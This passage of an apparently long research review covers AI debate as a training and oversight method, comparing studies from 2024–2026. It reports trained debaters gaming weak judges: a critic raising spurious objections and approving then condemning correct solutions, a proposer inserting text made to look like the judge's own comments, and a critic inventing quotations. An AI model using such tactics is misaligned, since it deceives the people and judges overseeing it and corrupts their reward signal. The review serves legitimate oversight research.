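The paper also describes two baselines, a model that answers directly and an ordinary recursive debate in which the opponent picks the subclaim to attack. It reports no results for either, so the experiment can't show whether the estimator's probabilities helped or hurt.

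### Exploitation or failure to learn

The abstract claims more than the results support. It reports that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses" or collapse into equilibria that carry no information. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator would have changed its behavior and earned rising rewards. The prover in this test did neither, and the paper describes it as a fixed policy that occasionally wins by chance.

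The part about uninformative behavior fits better, since an estimator that assigns 50% to every subclaim gives no information. But in an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing its strategy. Two models that can't follow the task may also stop changing, so the flat curves don't show whether the models reached an equilibrium.

Guan and Hou blame the failures on a mismatch between the rewards that the theory assumes and what gradient descent can learn from. They call the failures structural and say that scale doesn't explain them, yet they list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among their limitations. They also note that their setup failed to learn even without a debater trying to deceive anyone, and that they never measured obfuscation. The mismatch may well be real, but the experiment doesn't show whether it caused the failures or whether too few updates,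 noisy rewards or weak models did.

The experiment does show that a debater can produce irrelevant subclaims without being dishonest. The prover was not trying to lead the debate astray, but its subclaims drifted off the question within two rounds. Because these subclaims had little to do with the question, their verdicts at the leaf were noisy, and the estimator had nothing reliable to learn from.

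### Fixed claim types and an entailment check

To keep subclaims on the point, Guan and Hou propose two well-formedness rules. They haven't tested either.

One proposal replaces free-form subclaims with a short list of claim types, each with required fields. Examples of these types are quoting evidence, stating that something follows, stating a contradiction, and answering a smaller question. The proposal doesn't specify the fields. For a quotation, they would presumably be the quoted words and their place in the passage, which a program could check without any judgement.

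The other rule would remove subclaims that aren't logically connected to the claim above them. A separate model would decide whether one statement entails the other, or a program would measure how similar the two are in meaning. Guan and Hou suggest this mainly as a way to collect clean examples for training the estimator.

An entailment check would reject the remark from the primes debate that primes are more common among small numbers, because the claim that there are 9 primes up to 20 doesn't imply it. A similarity score might accept the remark, since both sentences are about primes. The entailment check helps an honest debater because, if a claim implies each of its subclaims, one false subclaim is enough to refute the claim.

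Checking that each subclaim follows from the claim doesn't guarantee that the subclaims add up to the claim. For example, "there is at least one prime up to 20" follows from "there are 9 primes up to 20". It is true, but it doesn't prove that there are 9. The rules would also need to check whether all the subclaims together imply the claim, which is close to the meta-question.

The rule would also disadvantage honest provers who have the kind of evidence that stability requires. A review may conclude that caffeine helps students learn, but this doesn't imply that any particular study found an effect, and no single study proves the conclusion. A strict entailment check would reject all the studies but accept the least stable arguments, those in which each step follows from the last.

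Obfuscated arguments easily satisfy both rules. In the RSA-2048 debate, the false claim implies both of its subclaims, and together they imply the claim, so every field could be filled in correctly. Guan and Hou plan to run a test with hidden flaws and deep trees last, only after the estimator's probabilities, the decompositions and the joint training are all stable.

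## A critic that agrees and then reverses: debate training in 2026

The debaters that Guan and Hou trained barely changed. In July 2026, another group of researchers reported training runs in which a debater did learn, and much of what it learned was how to get correct answers rejected. One debater proposes a solution, the other criticises it, and the judge rules on the whole solution. Because these debates never recurse into a subclaim, the study doesn't address stalling or the depth budget. It is relevant to refusal to commit, because the rules let the critic contradict what it had just said.

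### Four ways to train a problem solver

The researchers took their questions from the two hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta, and training changed only the debaters. In a second set of runs, the Qwen model also served as a stronger judge.

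They compared four protocols.

1. The proposer works alone and earns a reward when the judge accepts its solution. The researchers expected this to do worst.
2. The critic replies once to the solution before the judge decides.
3. The critic replies, the proposer answers, and the critic responds a second time before the judge decides.
4. The proposer works alone and earns a reward when its answer is actually correct. The researchers expected this to do best.

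With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate fell between the two extremes, as hoped. The four protocols were hard to tell apart with the Qwen judge, which could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

These results all come from a single random seed, so another set of runs might rank the protocols differently. The researchers also admit that they put more work into the debate prompts than into the lone proposer's prompts, and they present the results as an illustration.

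### Harsh objections and a late reversal

The critic learned to condemn every solution in the strongest terms, whether or not it had found a mistake. It would call a solution incomplete or say that it fell short of a proof, even though MATH problems ask for a final answer and a solution can be right without being a complete proof. The researchers call these objections spurious critiques.

In the four-turn debates, the critic also learned to save its attack for its last turn. In its first reply, it said that "the proposal appears correct". After the proposer answered, it declared the same proposal "INCORRECT". This probably worked so well because the proposer had nothing to rebut until the critic attacked, and by then it had no turns left.

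After about 50 training steps of the four-turn debates, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The stronger Qwen judge drifted the same way, but more slowly and less far.

Unlike the evasive debaters in OpenAI's free-text experiments, this critic took a position. Doing so carried no risk because the critic could drop the position when it no longer helped.

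### Why the solutions still improved

The proposer's accuracy kept rising even as the judge got worse. The researchers' explanation is that a proposer that will probably lose still does best by offering the best solution it can. This can work because the model made eight attempts at each question, and training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. An attempt that rarely won could still be reinforced if it won more often than the average.

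Suppose four of the eight attempts are correct. These acceptance rates are invented for illustration.

| The judge accepts | Average reward | Correct attempt, compared with average | Wrong attempt, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of correct, 10% of wrong solutions | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 20% of correct, 2% of wrong solutions | 0.11 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| 1% of both | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

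In the second row, the critic fools the judge into rejecting four out of five correct solutions. Training still pushes the proposer towards correct answers, but less than a quarter as strongly, so the proposer learns more slowly. In the third row, the critic fools the judge every time, so training no longer pushes the proposer towards correct answers and its learning stops.

Developers who plan to keep only the proposer's solutions and discard the rest of the debate might tolerate a lying critic. Researchers at Google DeepMind defend this view in their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and say that it may lie as long as the proposer's first answer is right. But the result of their early experiments was something like the third row of the table. Without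 limits on the length of its replies, the critic won almost every question and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

### Two proposals that turn out the same

The July researchers chose the one-sided format partly because, when each debater offered its own solution, the two solutions were often essentially the same. The debaters then agreed, if the rules allowed it, or argued about superficial or irrelevant details.

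Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also had one debater propose and the other criticise. They had dropped an earlier format with two proposers because debaters have no reason to engage with each other when the judge scores only their final answers.

As in Guan and Hou's experiment, nobody had to be dishonest for the arguments to become irrelevant. Debaters who agree on the substance but have to disagree to win will argue about side issues.

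Assigning the sides in advance is one way to guarantee that debaters disagree from the start. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did this with reading questions, giving one debater the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. But one debater must then always defend a false answer, and training can't improve the answers that the debaters would have chosen themselves.

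### Penalties and simultaneous endings

The July researchers blame the critic's behavior on two of their rules. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, so it has no reason to admit that a solution is right. The critic also speaks last. The researchers suggest a fix for each rule, but worry that new tricks will keep appearing as they patch the old ones.

The first fix is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. If the same judge decides whether the proposer has shown this, the rule relies on a model that has just accepted empty objections. A separate, more capable judge might do better, but it could then judge the solutions directly.

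Like the 2-point penalty in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, this penalty would keep some honest critics from pointing out real errors, because they would do better to stay quiet unless they were fairly sure of convincing the judge.

The critic could instead be free to agree. In a discussion of their work, Elasky and colleagues describe a plan to reward or penalise debaters only when they disagree, except that both lose if they agree on a wrong answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) offers some theoretical support for moving away from pure opposition, finding that opposing debaters can teach less well than cooperating ones. It also finds that learning through debate can become disproportionately less accurate when the judge's feedback is noisy. Early DeepMind experiments that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

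The second fix is to have both debaters write their final statements at the same time, which is meant to remove the advantage of speaking second. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 subjective questions, including moral dilemmas, and found a significant bias in favor of the second speaker when the debaters took turns.

If both debaters write their final statements simultaneously, the critic can't tailor its statement to the proposer's. But the critic can still agree in its first reply and then condemn the solution in its final statement, and the proposer can't answer an objection it hasn't seen.

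One message also has to come last on the page, and Elasky and colleagues always put the critic's second. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* showed each debate in both orders to cancel out the effect of order. This was possible because neither message in a round answered the other.

### Would cross-examination have caught the reversal?

Cross-examination, the questioning of a saved copy of the opponent, exposes contradictions that a debater would otherwise hide. Here the contradiction was already visible, because the critic approved the solution and then condemned it in the same debate. A copy saved at the first turn would only have repeated that the solution looked right. The debate lacked a rule that penalized the contradiction, such as the instruction to OpenAI's judges to assume that one side never lies.

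Saved copies would help more against the spurious objections. Suppose the proposer asks ten copies of the critic, saved after its final message, which line of the solution is wrong and what it should say. If the critic has found a real error, most copies should name the same line. If it has only called the solution incomplete, they will probably name different lines, or none. The proposer would need another turn to show this to the judge, and that would give the proposer the last word.

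A program could enforce the commitment, so that the judge doesn't have to notice a reversal. Elasky and colleagues had the critic record whether it agreed or disagreed before any speeches began, and did not let it switch sides afterwards. This rules out the reversal, but it also stops an honest critic from changing sides if it realises after the proposer's reply that its objection was mistaken.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* used a looser commitment rule, which required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning consistent with a general position on the topic. The rule was meant to stop debaters from drifting towards the same answer in different words. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards, but the experimenters didn't test debates without the rule, so its contribution is unknown. Weaker AI judges showed no consistent gain.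 Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be due to chance.

The rule was only an instruction in the prompt, and nobody trained those debaters to win. DeepMind's experiment suggests that training makes such instructions ineffective. One version of its prompt instructed the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another instructed it to present the strongest case against the solution, but the two critics ended up behaving the same way.

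### DeepMind's debates: one critique and a word limit

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each debate, and the proposer was rewarded according to the share of votes it won. The critic spoke only once, so it had no earlier statement to reverse. It lost points for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

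Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed steady, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Training on the correct answers themselves produced an accuracy of 77.3%.

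The gain in peak accuracy is small. The stability matters more because, on tasks without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

DeepMind's result looks much better than the July one, where the judge got worse during the debates. The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference partly to the task. The July debaters could already solve most of their problems at the start, and had only 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words, for each piece of reasoning. But the word limit on DeepMind's critic clearly mattered too, since without it the critic also overwhelmed the judge.

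The critic's behavior didn't improve much. It found genuine gaps in solutions, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and capping its replies at fifty words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem.

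With this weaker judge, letting the proposer answer the critic made the verdicts more reliable and the proposer nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were often no better than the critiques, full of capital letters and accusations.

A word limit leaves an honest critic less space to explain a subtle error. Limits on form can also hurt the proposer. When the researchers had a proposer without a critic write its solution as short numbered steps, so that the judge could check each one, the proposer's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

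### Best-of-N: optimising without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, looked for the same problems without retraining a model. It used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to the same question and the one the judge scores highest is used. The larger N is, the more strongly this process optimises for the judge's approval.

For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. That takes more than 50,000 model calls, which cost about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, so they could afford only 28 questions. These covered programming, formal proofs in the Lean language, and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

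On the programming questions, picking the solution the judge rated highest made the chosen solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the Lean proofs, a critic helped, but adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy.

Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy. DeepMind found the opposite in early tests, where a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer helped no more than no critic. Both results may be right, because best-of-N chooses an answer for each question separately and so can't discover a trick that works across all questions, such as impersonating the judge. A proposer in training can discover one, and a critic that doesn't change may never point it out. Arcadia Alignment's researchers themselves say that optimising the critic might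 start to matter once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one.

Their method also couldn't have produced July's reversal, because the critic spoke only once. But it did show how honest critics can give a judge good reason to doubt them. The debaters had no private space to reason, so a critic often announced several flaws, found that they weren't flaws, and only then reached a real one. A penalty for spurious objections would apply to this critic too.

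### When a weak judge listens to the critic

Elasky and colleagues did no training and tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers. Their first version covered code and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, with five debater-judge pairs. They scored the judge with a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, which matters because a lone proposer tends to talk the judge into agreement. In one pairing, a judge that approved everything would have been right 60.8% of the time but scored only 0.378 out of 1.

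A critic raised this score by about 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. A June 2026 update by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics and reported gains in five of eight pairings.

Debate was compared with a proposer arguing for its solution unopposed. In one of the mathematics pairings that counted as a success, between two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.746 and the unopposed proposer scored 0.682. But a judge who read only the solution scored 0.750, so the critic mostly just undid the harm of one-sided argument.

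Debate helped on code and puzzles in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge checked less once a critic appeared. For example, without a critic, the smaller gpt-oss model worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16–31%.

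Judges that benefited also relied on the critic. With the stronger Qwen debaters, the judge's recall (the share of cases it got right) was about 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The questions that fool a critic are probably harder, which accounts for some of the gap, but the researchers suspect the judge was largely accepting the critic's opinion without scrutiny.

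That works well as long as the critic tries to be right. These critics had no reward for winning, and a commenter objected that this made the debate little more than an elaborate way of grading. The July critic was rewarded for winning, and it learned to exploit a judge's habit of trusting critics.

Rebuttals made little difference here. In the successful pairings on code and puzzles, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. DeepMind's rebuttals helped only when the judge was weak and the critic had learned to bluff.

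### Borrowing from competitive debate

In May 2026, after seeing an early presentation of the July project, a former high-school debater proposed that AI debate borrow its rules from American policy debate, in which two teams of two argue for about ninety minutes. Each speaker gives a constructive speech to build the team's case, takes questions from the other side, and later gives a shorter rebuttal.

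The speeches have time limits, so many debaters read at around 300 words a minute, a practice known as spreading. An eight-minute speech at that speed holds about 2,400 words. Flooding the other side with arguments works because judges generally treat an unanswered argument as conceded, however weak it was.

In propose–critique–decide debates, this convention would help a critic who raises spurious objections. "Step 4 is unjustified" takes four words, and showing that step 4 is justified might take forty. A critic with 150 words could raise fifteen such objections, and a proposer with the same allowance couldn't answer them all. A word limit alone doesn't fix this, but limiting the critic to one objection per turn would. Recursive debate has a similar effect because only one objection goes forward to the next round.

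The same convention would work against the reversal, though, because a critic that called the solution correct in its first reply has dropped every objection it could have raised in that reply.

Policy debate also bans new arguments in the rebuttals, and the order of speaking flips so that the side defending the proposal speaks last. The ban would rule out the July critic's last-minute attack. It would also stop an honest critic from reporting an error it noticed late, unless the proposer's reply had introduced the error. A dishonest critic could get around the ban by making a vague remark early on, such as that the middle of the solution looks thin, and later turning it into a full attack. The judge would then have to decide whether the attack was new.

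Barring new material also doesn't stop debaters from swaying judges with rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested this kind of debate on 369 people, who each read one debate about a detective story and named the culprit. The rules forbade new evidence in the rebuttals, but verdicts still shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards a side that used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early anchor for the reader's judgement, whether or not that side was right.

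In policy debate, cross-examiners question the live opponent, whose answers normally bind their team. After the critic's first reply, the proposer could ask whether the critic accepts the final answer. An evasive critic would have to choose. It could tailor its answer, which a saved copy could not do, but it could not reverse that answer later. An honest critic that gave a careless yes would also be bound by it.

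Former competitors who replied to the proposal were cautious. One, who had won a major international tournament, thought human formats were more useful for learning how debate fails than how to make it work, since debaters adopt buzzwords and talk very fast when judges reward these habits. Another, who now works on AI debate, said the most competitive formats had turned into games in which teams often ignore the announced topic. Extra speaking roles would also make it harder to train one model against itself and to prove anything about the result.

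The proposal presents such failures as a reason to refine the rules further but includes no experiments. These conventions also all rely on a judge who remembers what each side said and enforces the rules against a confident speaker. The Llama judge in the July study accepted a critic's condemnation of a solution that the same critic had approved two messages earlier.
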